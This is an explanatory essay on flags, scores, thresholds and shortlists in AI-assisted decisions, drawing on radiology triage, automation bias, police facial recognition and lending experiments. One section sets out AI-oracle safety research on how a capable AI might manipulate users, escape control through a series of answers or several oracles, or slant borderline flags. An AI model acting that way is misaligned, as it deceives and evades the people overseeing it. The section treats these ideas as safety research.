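# Do flags, scores and shortlists keep human judgment in AI-assisted decisions?

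## What is a coarse AI output, and why would anyone choose one?

Radiology triage software analyses medical scans as they reach a hospital and alerts a clinician when one looks urgent. In the United States, a federal regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080, allows the software to notify designated clinicians that a scan needs early review, but not to mark any place on the image or remove a case from the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, states in its order *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) that the ordinary way of reading scans "remains the default option for all cases".

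The rule grew out of a single product, ContaCT, which the company Viz.ai asked the FDA to classify in 2017. ContaCT looks for blockages in the large arteries of the brain, a common cause of stroke. When it finds a suspected blockage, it texts a stroke specialist while the hospital's first-line provider is still doing the standard review, which may bring the specialist in sooner. When the FDA allowed the program onto the market in 2018, it announced that the specialist still has to review the images on a clinical workstation. The specialist can preview the images on a phone, but the previews are compressed and for information only, according to the clearance text republished by Innolitics.

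To send that text message, the program must have computed at least how closely the scan resembles scans with a blocked artery, but the clinician receives only the message. FDA's *Product Classification*, the agency's database entry for these devices, states that the software "does not provide information from the image analysis other than triage and notification".

A coarse output is designed to give the user less information than the system has computed. Radiology uses such outputs, and so do other fields. Judges see risk categories for defendants, child-protection workers see scores for families, content moderators work through queues of flagged posts, and recruiters receive shortlists of applicants. In all of these settings a person is supposed to make the decision, but it is an open question whether they do, or whether the system has in effect already made it without anyone examining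 how.

Developers don't have to limit their software to a flag. A related FDA category, the medical image analyzer, covers software that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces a special status for software that drafts the whole radiology report. But developers still release software that provides only a flag. In *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*, Hall (2026) reported in November on a new program that flags abdominal scans for nine suspected problems, including a perforated bowel and a large aortic aneurysm. The developer argues that a scan ordered as routine can turn out to be urgent, and that it helps to see that scan early on a busy shift.

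### One patient, five outputs

Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to the hospital at night with weakness on her right side and has a brain scan. The software estimates a 34% chance of a blocked artery, based mostly on image features around one vessel on the left. (The numbers are invented.) The form of the output determines how much of this information the doctor sees.

A *score* is a number that gives the estimated chance of an outcome, without reasons. If the doctor sees "34%", she can tell that the program estimated a blockage to be less likely than not, but she can't tell which vessel might be blocked.

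A *band* is one of a few ordered categories that the designers group scores into. If "medium" runs from 10% to 40%, the doctor sees "medium" whether the patient's score is 11% or 39%.

A *flag* is a yes-or-no mark showing that a case has passed a limit set in the system, called the *threshold*. With a threshold of 30%, the woman's scan gets the same flag as that of a patient at 95%. Raising the threshold to 35% removes her flag, even though nothing about her has changed.

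A *shortlist* is a small set of options or cases that the system picks for a person to choose from. For the night radiologist, it might be five of the sixty waiting scans to consider reading first, or three possible diagnoses for this patient.

A *recommendation* names an action to take, such as "call the team that removes clots", whereas the other forms describe the case. It can be as short as a flag, so length is a poor guide to how much an output leaves for people to decide. A flag can also include a small recommendation. The ContaCT notification, as Innolitics reproduces the text, recommends that the specialist review the images, but it doesn't recommend a treatment.

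### The argument over holding back

The argument for coarse outputs is that people can accept a fuller answer without checking it. If the software had circled the artery and written "blocked", a tired doctor could agree in a second, and the hospital's record would look the same as if she had studied the scan. An alert gives her no location to confirm and no reasoning to adopt, so she has to base any decision about treatment on the image and the patient.

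Some evidence suggests that marks pull attention away from whatever they leave unmarked. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts labelled text with or without machine suggestions. Among the nontrivial items for which the machine had offered no suggestion, the median expert with suggestions labelled 58%, compared with 74% for the median expert working unaided. This result comes from a text task and may not carry over to scans, but if it does, a ban on marking the image would prevent that loss. Explanations supplied by an AI can also do harm. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which misleading explanations lowered people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

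In principle, a coarse output also makes mistakes less harmful. Every scan stays in the queue, so a false alert should take a few minutes of a specialist's time, and if the AI misses a blockage, the patient should lose only the head start that an alert would have given.

All of this assumes that the person checks the image herself, and a bare flag gives her little help with that. If the program circles an artery, a doctor can look there and see whether the vessel is open. If she has only an alert and finds nothing wrong, she cannot tell whether the program erred or she did, because she cannot see what set it off, such as a shadow or a patient who moved. The FDA doubts that users catch faults unaided. In April 2026 it refused a petition to exempt triage software and three other kinds of radiology AI from review before sale. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*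 that the agency rejected the petition's claim that radiologists readily detect safety-relevant changes in such devices by looking at the images. The agency answered that nobody may know whether the output matched an individual patient's disease until the output has already led to a misdiagnosis.

Another problem is that the doctor sees only which side of the threshold the patient fell on, and somebody generally chose that threshold before the patient arrived. This matters most when the program doesn't flag a scan. The FDA sent providers a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), because information from real-world use suggested they might not know that these stroke programs were for prioritising only. The agency reminded them that a scan without a flag may still show a blockage, and that a given program may not cover every vessel in the brain.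 In a 2026 comment to the FDA, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) similarly warned that radiology AI may fail without any visible malfunction.

When triage software moves one patient up the list, it moves others down. The FDA's 2020 order lists this among the software's risks, since alerts may delay the review of other patients' images. The man with the sore abdomen waits longer, although no clinician decided that he should. A program can therefore determine who gets a doctor's attention first even if it gives no advice about treatment.

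How much weight each side deserves depends largely on whether people who receive a flag still read the case as carefully as they would have without it.

### Automation bias

Psychologists have studied a version of that question since the 1990s, at first mostly in aviation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. It produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when the doctor sends for the clot team because of a false alert. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when she sends the seventy-year-old home because the program gave no alert.

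*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an early experiment on both, which compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, a report by Skitka to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

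Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

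Retellings of the experiment can easily omit that students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for students without it. Students with the aid got about eleven more of the ordinary events right, but about six fewer of the twelve on which it failed. Whether the aid is worth using depends on what those twelve events are, and if they are the emergencies, it does far more harm than good.

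This aid named the action to take, so the commission errors are evidence about recommendations rather than coarse outputs. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites research in which the bias was greater when aids issued specific instructions than when they only supported analysis. That gives flags some advantage over recommendations. But the omission errors occurred when the aid gave no prompt, and a flagging system gives none in most cases, so those errors don't favor flags.

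The participants were also students earning course credit, and the effect may be smaller among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Five of the nine used online gig workers on tasks in which they had no stake. All four studies without the bias used domain experts on tasks in their field, and when such experts did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. There are only a few studies here, but they are a reason to be cautious about using laboratory error rates to estimate a hospital's.

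The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including those for medical diagnostics, and that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Its main example is an experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections and missed more wrong figures than the others. Bonus payments for accuracy made no consistent difference. People sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it.

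### What counts as judging

A signature on a decision is weak evidence that anyone exercised judgment. Meaningful judgment requires that the person weigh evidence beyond the AI's output, be free to depart from that output, and do so more often when it is wrong.

Weighing other evidence takes more than having it on the screen. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish "weak" automation bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a "strong" form, in which they see it and defer to the machine anyway. Neither form counts as judgment. The evidence may be the scan itself or *private information*, which the person knows about the case and the system does not. For example, the woman's daughter might mention on the phone that the weakness is ten years old.

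A reviewer's freedom to depart from an AI output depends mostly on the workplace. A reviewer who has formal permission to disagree but only twenty seconds per case has little of that freedom. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors made under an unreasonable workload from automation bias altogether, because those operators had no fair chance to verify anything.

People most often skip the requirement that *overrides*, human decisions that go against the system's output, track the system's errors, perhaps because overrides are so easy to count. Suppose two reviewers each see 100 flagged cases, ten of them wrongly flagged, and each overrides ten flags. One reviewer overrides eight of the ten wrong flags and two of the ninety right ones. The other overrides one of the wrong flags and nine of the right ones, which is 10% of each. Both have an override rate of 10%, but the second reviewer's choices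 are no better than chance. Beck and colleagues measured both undercorrection, where people let a wrong suggestion stand, and overcorrection, where they changed a right one.

A bare flag makes it easier than a score does to tell whether reviewers use information beyond the AI's output. Every flagged case has the same output, so a reviewer who rejects mainly incorrect flags must be using something else to tell them apart. With a score, a reviewer could do better than chance without opening a file, by rejecting the cases just above the threshold.

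The radiology rule does well on the first two counts, at least as written, because a radiologist reads every scan and the standard of care stays the default. It has no requirement on the third. Manufacturers must show that their software triages scans effectively, for instance by shortening the time to review, and report the algorithm's accuracy, but they do not have to show that clinicians disregard incorrect flags.

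## What has already been decided when a flag appears?

The stroke patient with the invented 34% score got a flag because the threshold was 30%. Whoever chose that threshold judged, knowingly or not, how much worse it is to miss a blocked artery than to call a specialist unnecessarily.

The formula behind that choice is short. Assume that the scores are *calibrated*, so that of every 100 patients who score 34%, about 34 really have a blockage. Call a patient's score p, the cost of a false alarm C_FP (for "false positive") and the cost of a miss C_FN (for "false negative"). A flag turns out to be a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so flagging costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Not flagging costs p × C_FN on average. Flagging is therefore at least as cheap as not flagging when

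p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

and the right-hand side is the threshold.

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If it is 4 times as bad, the threshold is 20%. By the same formula, a 30% threshold makes sense only if a missed blockage is about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary alert, which is hard to defend for a stroke. The specialist who gets the text message might object to that ratio, but she sees neither it nor the threshold.

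Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold this way and pointed out that it can be right to act as if something is true even when it is probably false. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Correct decisions can also lead to harm, and the formula can include that harm. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They put the share of patients who die or suffer severe harm at 95% for a missed cancer, 5% for needless surgery on a benign tumour, and 15% for a cancer that doctors find and treat. Finding a cancer therefore lowers that share by 80 percentage points, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

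Developers often skip this exercise and choose the threshold from the data, for instance by taking the one that produces the fewest wrong classifications. Wynants and colleagues object that this treats a needless operation and an undetected cancer as equally bad. In their data, this method sets the threshold at 31%, though it would be 50% if the scores were perfectly calibrated. The model then detects 88% of the cancers instead of 98%, but correctly clears 85% of the benign tumours instead of 61%. A surgeon who sees only "high risk" or "low risk" can't tell which of these trade-offs someone has chosen for her.

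Experts who do consider the consequences still disagree about where to set a threshold. In 2013 the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology lowered the accepted risk threshold for preventing cardiovascular disease, and the US Preventive Services Task Force later raised it. Wynants and colleagues add that doctors and patients tend to value the outcomes differently, and that patients' views matter more.

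### Reading one flag among 1,160

Flags are easy to misread even when the threshold is well chosen. Suppose a program screens 10,000 people for a condition with a base rate of 2%, so 200 of them have it. The program flags 90% of the people who have the condition (its *sensitivity*) and leaves unflagged 90% of those who don't (its *specificity*).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
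| Has the condition | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Does not have it | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,160 flags, 180 are right, which gives a positive predictive value of 15.5%. Although the program is 90% accurate overall, more than five in six of its flags are wrong because people without the condition far outnumber those with it. An unflagged person very probably doesn't have the condition, since only 20 of those 8,840 people do. But if reviewers open only the flagged files, no human judges those 20 cases.

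How often a flag is right also depends on how common the condition is where the program is used. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the condition, 69% of the same program's flags are right, assuming its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A doctor who moves between a general ward and the clinic would see identical alerts but should react to them quite differently.

Scores have the same weakness. Elkan proved a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes, assuming that people with the condition look the same in both places, and so do people without it. If a program calibrated where 10% of cases are real is moved to a hospital where 2% are, a case it scores at 20% has a true probability of about 4.4%. If the hospital keeps the threshold at 20%, it is in effect treating a miss as about 22 times as bad as a false alarm. The designers had meant 4 times,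 so the value judgment has changed without anyone deciding to change it.

Because a flag looks the same however far past the threshold a case fell, even a careful reviewer can close the wrong file. Say the threshold is 5%, and the program flags one patient at 6% and another at 95%. A reviewer who knows the figures in the table, but not the scores, can do no better than treat each of them as a 15.5% case. She phones both families and learns something reassuring, a fact five times as common among people without the condition as among people with it. That brings her estimate down to about 3.5% for each patient, which is under the threshold, so she closes both files. Had she seen the scores, the same phone calls would have left the first patient at about 1.3% and the second at about 79%. (The sums assume that the program had not already used that fact, or anything closely tied to it.)

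This reviewer closed the file of someone who very probably had the condition, though she made no mistake. She weighed private information correctly and was free to disagree with the program.

To interpret a flag, she would need to know the threshold, how false alarms were weighed against missed cases in setting it, and the positive predictive value and miss rate among cases like hers rather than in the developer's test set. It would also help to know what information the program used, so that she doesn't count the same evidence twice, once in the flag and once in her own reading of the file. A hospital could provide all of this in a training session or a line of small print. But she would still need the score, or at least a score band, to tell the 6% patient from the 95% patient.

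### Why less information can't help a perfect reasoner

A general result in decision theory, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, shows that someone who updates correctly on evidence never gains, on average, from seeing a coarser version of the same signal, such as a flag instead of a score. A reviewer who has the score and knows the threshold can work out the flag and do exactly what she would have done with the flag alone. She can also follow plans that the flag alone would not allow.

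Lyu, Suen and Zhang (2023) state in *Coarse Information Design* that if information is free, a single decision-maker does best with all of it. They also consider a designer who can send only a few categories. If the decision-maker benefits from more information, the categories should be narrowest where cases are most common and where a small change in the estimate matters most to the decision. The best cutoffs therefore depend on who is deciding and what they are deciding. Lyu and colleagues compare a summary of a research report written for the head of engineering with one written for the chief executive. Similarly, a threshold that suits a stroke specialist may be wrong for the manager who allocates beds, even though both might receive the same alert.

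Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, note that if a decision rests on a calibrated score alone, applying a threshold to the score is the best policy. A reviewer who knows only that score, and who accepts the designers' view of how serious each kind of error is, therefore loses nothing by following the flag. But there is little reason to employ such a reviewer. Organisations keep a person in the process largely because she may know things that the system doesn't, and when she does, the detail missing from the flag starts to matter.

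So if people do better with flags than with scores, the flags must be correcting some human error. For example, a reviewer might dismiss every score below 50% as "probably nothing", although a 6% chance of a stroke is well worth a look, and a flag would get her to open the file. Flags may also help because people have limited time and attention, while the theorem assumes that reading takes neither.

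Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that, even with perfectly calibrated scores, there are situations in which every policy of trusting higher scores more falls short of the best one. Scores that are right on average may be wrong among the cases where the reviewer already has a strong view. Among patients who worry the doctor, for example, those scoring 40% might turn out to be ill more often than those scoring 60%. The best policy would then be to treat the lower score as more alarming, but a sensible doctor would do the opposite.

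*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a card-guessing experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and then saw an AI's estimate of the chance that it was red. They could then change their guess. In three groups the AI's estimates were equally well calibrated, but the experimenters skewed the cards shown to two of them. In one of those two, the skew made people's own confidence differ from the AI's. When people in this group started with the wrong guess, they ended on the best one at least 15 percentage points less often than people in the other two groups. Adjusting the AI's estimates to fit people's own confidence recovered only about 2 points.

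The card game result is evidence that full scores can mislead people, but it doesn't show that flags would do better, because no group saw a bare flag. Experiments on loan decisions and fact-checking have compared flags and scores more directly.

### Can one bit manipulate anyone?

Some AI safety researchers favour short outputs for a different reason. They worry that a very capable AI could manipulate people through its answers, and an AI that can answer only yes or no has little opportunity to do so.

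Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, develop this argument for an *oracle*, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They deliberately assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, earns its highest reward by escaping human control, and has at least one possible message that would get it released. Their "low-bandwidth" design forces the oracle to choose from a list of answers that people have good reason to think safe. In the extreme case the list contains only "yes" and "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke think either word is highly unlikely to free the oracle. For more general answers, designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

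This can be measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A flag carries at most 1 bit, and in the screening example it carries only about half a bit, since anyone could guess that a given case would probably go unflagged. A shortlist of 5 cases out of 100 carries about 26 bits, because there are about 75 million ways to choose them. By this measure, a system has much more room to steer its user with a recruiter's shortlist than with a flag.

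But people install flagging programs to check many cases. Over the 10,000 cases in the example, the flags carry roughly 5,200 bits in total, about as much as a paragraph of ordinary text stored on a computer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke anticipated this. They call it crucial that the oracle's reward be *episodic*, meaning that the oracle is rewarded only for its next answer and has no stake in what happens many questions later. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous together. Using several oracles raises the same problem. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to specify, but the designers trust no message longer than 5 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Because the combined answer could be harmful even if each half is harmless, Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this only if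 people can check the first half, and settle that oracle's reward, before they ask for the second.

Most flagging software in hospitals and courts probably meets the episodic condition without anyone having planned it, because developers train it to get each case right separately. This training gives it no incentive to work towards an escape. But the condition applies only to the system's reward, and the system's owner may well have interests that run across thousands of cases. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 cases lie so close to the threshold that either answer would be defensible. If the program flags the borderline cases from one district and passes over those from another, it can redirect a year of investigations. A reviewer who opened any single file would find nothing wrong, so someone has to add up the flags across cases to find the pattern. Skewed training data can produce the same pattern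 by accident, and limiting the output to one bit prevents neither the deliberate nor the accidental version.

An answer can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions to ask a low-bandwidth oracle are those where naming an outcome makes it likely, because the oracle is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". In their small simulation of a related design, investors and customers reacted to a predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 with no prediction earned 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. Flags that start investigations may have a similar effect, since people who look harder at someone tend to find more.

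Counting bits also leaves out how much depends on each answer. In *Contest* (2019), an online call for good questions to ask oracles, Armstrong repeated that a short list of answers restricts the potential for manipulation. A commenter replied that a milder form of the problem remains. If one option on the list would stop a dangerous AI from arising, an oracle that stood to gain from that AI would need only one short answer to recommend a different option. Low bandwidth therefore protects well against persuasion, since a flag cannot flatter or threaten anybody, but much less against a system that is wrong or slanted about the question it was asked.

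### Who sets the threshold

The person who sets the threshold affects every case at once. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto set it after the hospital's data team shows them a table of possible thresholds and the number of alerts each would produce. In an illustrative project with 930 cases over ten months, a threshold of 0.192 gives 494 alerts and misses 51 of the 205 real cases. Raising the threshold to 0.586 reduces the alerts to 72 but increases the number of missed cases to 166.

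Yan and colleagues say openly that staffing drives the choice of threshold. If an alert is meant to prompt a consultation with a palliative care specialist, and specialists are scarce, the team may prefer about seven alerts a month to 49. This is reasonable, because an alert that nobody can answer does no good. But by the cost formula, if the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.586 implies that a false alarm is about 1.4 times as bad as a miss. The clinicians may not believe that, and may simply have time for only seven consultations. A doctor who joins the ward a year later and sees no alert on a child's record could easily take this for a medical opinion, when it partly reflects how many specialists the hospital had when the threshold was set.

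The Toronto clinicians at least choose their own threshold and see what they are giving up. UK police have used a face-search tool under very different conditions. An officer can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns possible matches that score above a threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests, forces run around 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at any match, and they must find other evidence before acting on it.

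In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that the facial recognition tool was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) documents that the council then ordered a higher threshold for matches. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

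At 25,000 searches a month, that setting determines whether officers see a possible suspect in roughly 10,000 of them. A higher threshold presumably leaves some offenders unidentified, so there is a real argument for either choice. As in the cancer example, reducing false alarms means more misses, but here the false alarms fall much more heavily on some groups. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the laboratory's false match rates as 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* links the significant differences between groups to a match threshold of 0.8.

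Hardly anyone outside the police and the Home Office had a say in the trade-off. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of it. The Home Office's summary, published that December, described results "at the operational setting used by police" without giving the setting. The Home Office and the NPCC also refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces were using.

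Secrecy of this kind is avoidable. For live facial recognition, which scans crowds in real time, the College of Policing advises that false alerts should in most situations affect no more than one in 1,000 people who pass the cameras. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that some live systems use a threshold of 0.6. These published figures don't apply to the database search, which is a different use of the technology, but outsiders can at least debate them.

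The Home Office's main answer to the bias was that trained people check every match. Those checks are difficult because the software selects faces that resemble the suspect, so a wrong match may look convincing. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on how the checks work in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. They also found that, in a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches and taken inappropriate action. The Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm by December 2025, and in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*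 (2026) it announced plans for an independent watchdog over police use of such tools.

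## Do people decide better with a coarse signal than with the full score?

Two teams of economists each tested this by keeping an AI the same and changing only how much detail people saw in its estimates. Loan specialists decided better with a yes-or-no signal than with the full score, while fact-checkers did about equally well with three levels and with the full score.

### Loan specialists with a yes-or-no signal

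Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, recruited 149 people in the United States who had worked in lending for 12 years on average. Each read shortened versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit. The shortened versions listed the loan size, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three outside credit scores. For each application, participants estimated the chance that the applicant would repay on time, then approved or denied the loan. Home Credit had made these loans, so Dreyfuss and Hoong knew who had repaid. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

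After a practice round, each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions. They had no AI help in one and saw the AI's estimate as a number from 0 to 100 in another. In the other three, they saw only whether that number was above or below a threshold of 30, 50 or 70. They knew the threshold and how the AI performed on either side of it, which is more than most people who receive flags know.

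| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The full score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

Approving everybody would have been right 66% of the time. The 50 signal beat the full score by 4 points, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points. Adjusting for which applications people happened to see reduces the gap to about 3 points. The result is statistically significant but not overwhelming. The full score's 2-point advantage over no AI could easily be due to chance.

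Specialists also decided about three seconds faster with the 50 signal than with the full score. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let them choose an assistant at the end, 69 took the full score, 45 took a yes-or-no signal and 35 wanted no AI.

The other two thresholds, 30 and 70, didn't help. A wrong approval and a wrong denial cost the specialists the same amount, so the cost formula from the previous section gives a threshold of 50. At a threshold of 30, an applicant with a score of 40 gets a "yes" even though the AI estimates that they probably won't repay on time. At 70, an applicant with a score of 65, who should get a loan, gets the same "no" as one with a score of 5. The specialists partly adjusted for this. The higher the threshold, the more loans they approved after a "yes" and the fewer they denied after a "no". But they still had no way to tell from a "no" whether the applicant's score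 was 65 or 5.

Letting the specialists pick the threshold might not have helped. Many chose a threshold above 50 when asked for their ideal setting, perhaps because lenders train them to look for clearly good applicants.

### How losing detail can help

Blackwell's result implies that a perfect reasoner can't decide better with a coarser signal than with the full score, so any improvement must come from how people use the score. Dreyfuss and Hoong compare a real specialist with an ideal one who has the same information and combines it correctly. They call the cases that the two would decide differently "disagreement regions", and a well-placed threshold shrinks those regions.

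In an invented example, a specialist has mild doubts about an applicant and trusts the AI less than she should, so she will approve only if the score is at least 70. The ideal specialist would approve at 50 or above, so the two disagree about such applicants who score between 50 and 70. If a yes-or-no signal set at 50 replaces the score, "yes" covers everyone from 50 to 100, with an average of perhaps 78. That average is above her threshold of 70, so she approves all such applicants who get a "yes", as the ideal specialist would.

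The same pooling makes strong cases look weaker. If she had serious doubts and needed a score of 85, a "yes" that averages 78 would not persuade her, so she would refuse even an applicant at 95 whom she would have approved had she seen the number. The signal therefore helps when she disagrees mildly with the AI but hurts when she disagrees strongly, and its overall effect depends on which is more common. In the experiment, the 50 signal brought specialists closer to the AI when their own estimate of repayment was between about 40% and 90%. Outside that range, they mostly went with their own view.

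People can also trust an AI too much. A standard way to write down both errors is

odds of repayment = odds from her own reading × (strength of the AI's evidence)^α

where the strength is the factor by which the AI's evidence ought to multiply the odds, given what she already knows. An ideal reasoner has α = 1. If the evidence should multiply the odds by 9, someone with α = 0.5 multiplies them by only 3, and someone with α = 2 multiplies them by 81. The person with α = 2 might approve a doubtful applicant on a score of 40. If she sees only "no, below 50", she has no number to overreact to, and she denies the loan.

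Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knew how a biased specialist had read each application, some yes-or-no signal would always lead to better decisions than the full score. If the specialist overweights the AI, the signal could produce the ideal decision every time. If the specialist badly underweights the AI, the signal would improve decisions but not make them all ideal, because the designer would have to move the threshold away from the ideal to make the signal persuasive enough.

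Designers usually don't know how each person has read each case. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best single threshold is then close to the one a perfect reasoner would choose using only the AI's score. This requires that small changes in the threshold hardly affect who follows the signal, and that the cases in which people follow it resemble cases in general. Both conditions seem plausible for lending, but less so where reviewers have striking private information about one kind of case, because the cases in which they follow the AI would then be unusual.

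### The gain came from following the AI

The AI had access to everything the specialists saw, and more. Once its score was known, a specialist's own assessment added nothing to the prediction. Someone who approved every applicant scoring above 50 and denied the rest would have been right 82% of the time, eight percentage points more than the specialists with the best signal. Dreyfuss and Hoong write that the specialists were using their own judgment, "albeit erroneously in this case".

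The AI was still wrong about 18% of the applicants, but nothing in the file showed which ones. A specialist would have needed luck to depart from it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, so this task left no room for meaningful judgment. The decisions improved because the specialists deferred more to the AI. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a coarse signal can get people to follow an AI that is more accurate than they are, but not that the signal made anyone a better judge of loans.

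The differences between specialists fit this reading. Men and women did equally well unaided, but the 50 signal raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6. Dreyfuss and Hoong connect this gap with other research on men's greater willingness to adopt AI. Specialists who believed they had little information that the AI lacked gained 7.4 points, compared with 4.2 for the others. Less experienced specialists, who did worse unaided, also gained more.

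Dreyfuss and Hoong also suggest fitting the threshold to the person. They used each specialist's past decisions to estimate which of the three signals would suit that specialist best. This matching moved 30% of them to a threshold of 70 and 15% to a threshold of 30, for a predicted gain of another 2.5 points. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) registers a trial of personal thresholds with 200 to 300 loan staff.

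Personal thresholds would make the hidden choice behind a flag harder to examine. For an applicant who scores 60, one specialist might read "above 50" and another "below 70". Both statements are true, but the designer chose each threshold to counter that reader's habits. Specialists who don't know how the thresholds were chosen may think the AI's assessment of the applicant has changed.

### Fact-checkers with more or less of the score

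In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tried to predict how well people would do with a signal of any coarseness, without testing each one. In July 2024 they had 1,501 members of an online research panel judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. Beside each statement they saw a calibrated estimate of the chance that it was true, made by OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access.

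Agarwal and colleagues used these answers to estimate a curve, V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see an AI estimate of x. Anyone who simply followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. People do better than the AI alone where V(x) is higher than that probability.

When the AI's estimate was 50%, it was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time, so they had private information, probably largely from their searches. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and people with the full score were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

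The estimated V(x) curve also implies that coarsening the score can only lower people's accuracy or leave it unchanged. If a designer merges several scores into one message, people see the average of those scores, and their accuracy is the height of the curve at that average. Because the curve is convex (it bends upwards at both ends), that accuracy is never higher than the average of the accuracies at the separate scores.

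How much accuracy people lose with a coarse signal depends on which estimates the designer merges. Agarwal and colleagues divided the estimates into three bands, with cutoffs at 40% and 68%. They predicted that people would be right about 73% of the time in the low band, 64% in the middle and 79% in the high one, or 73.2% overall. Within each band the curve is nearly straight, so merging the estimates there loses almost no accuracy. If the designer merges all the estimates, people know only that about 65% of the statements are true, and predicted accuracy falls to 67.3%.

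In September 2024 they tested these predictions on 2,000 new participants.

| What people saw | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The full score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| One of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| No AI estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The prediction for the full score is the July result. The small difference between the full score and three levels could easily be due to chance. Without the AI, people did better than predicted, apparently because the statements the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for people.

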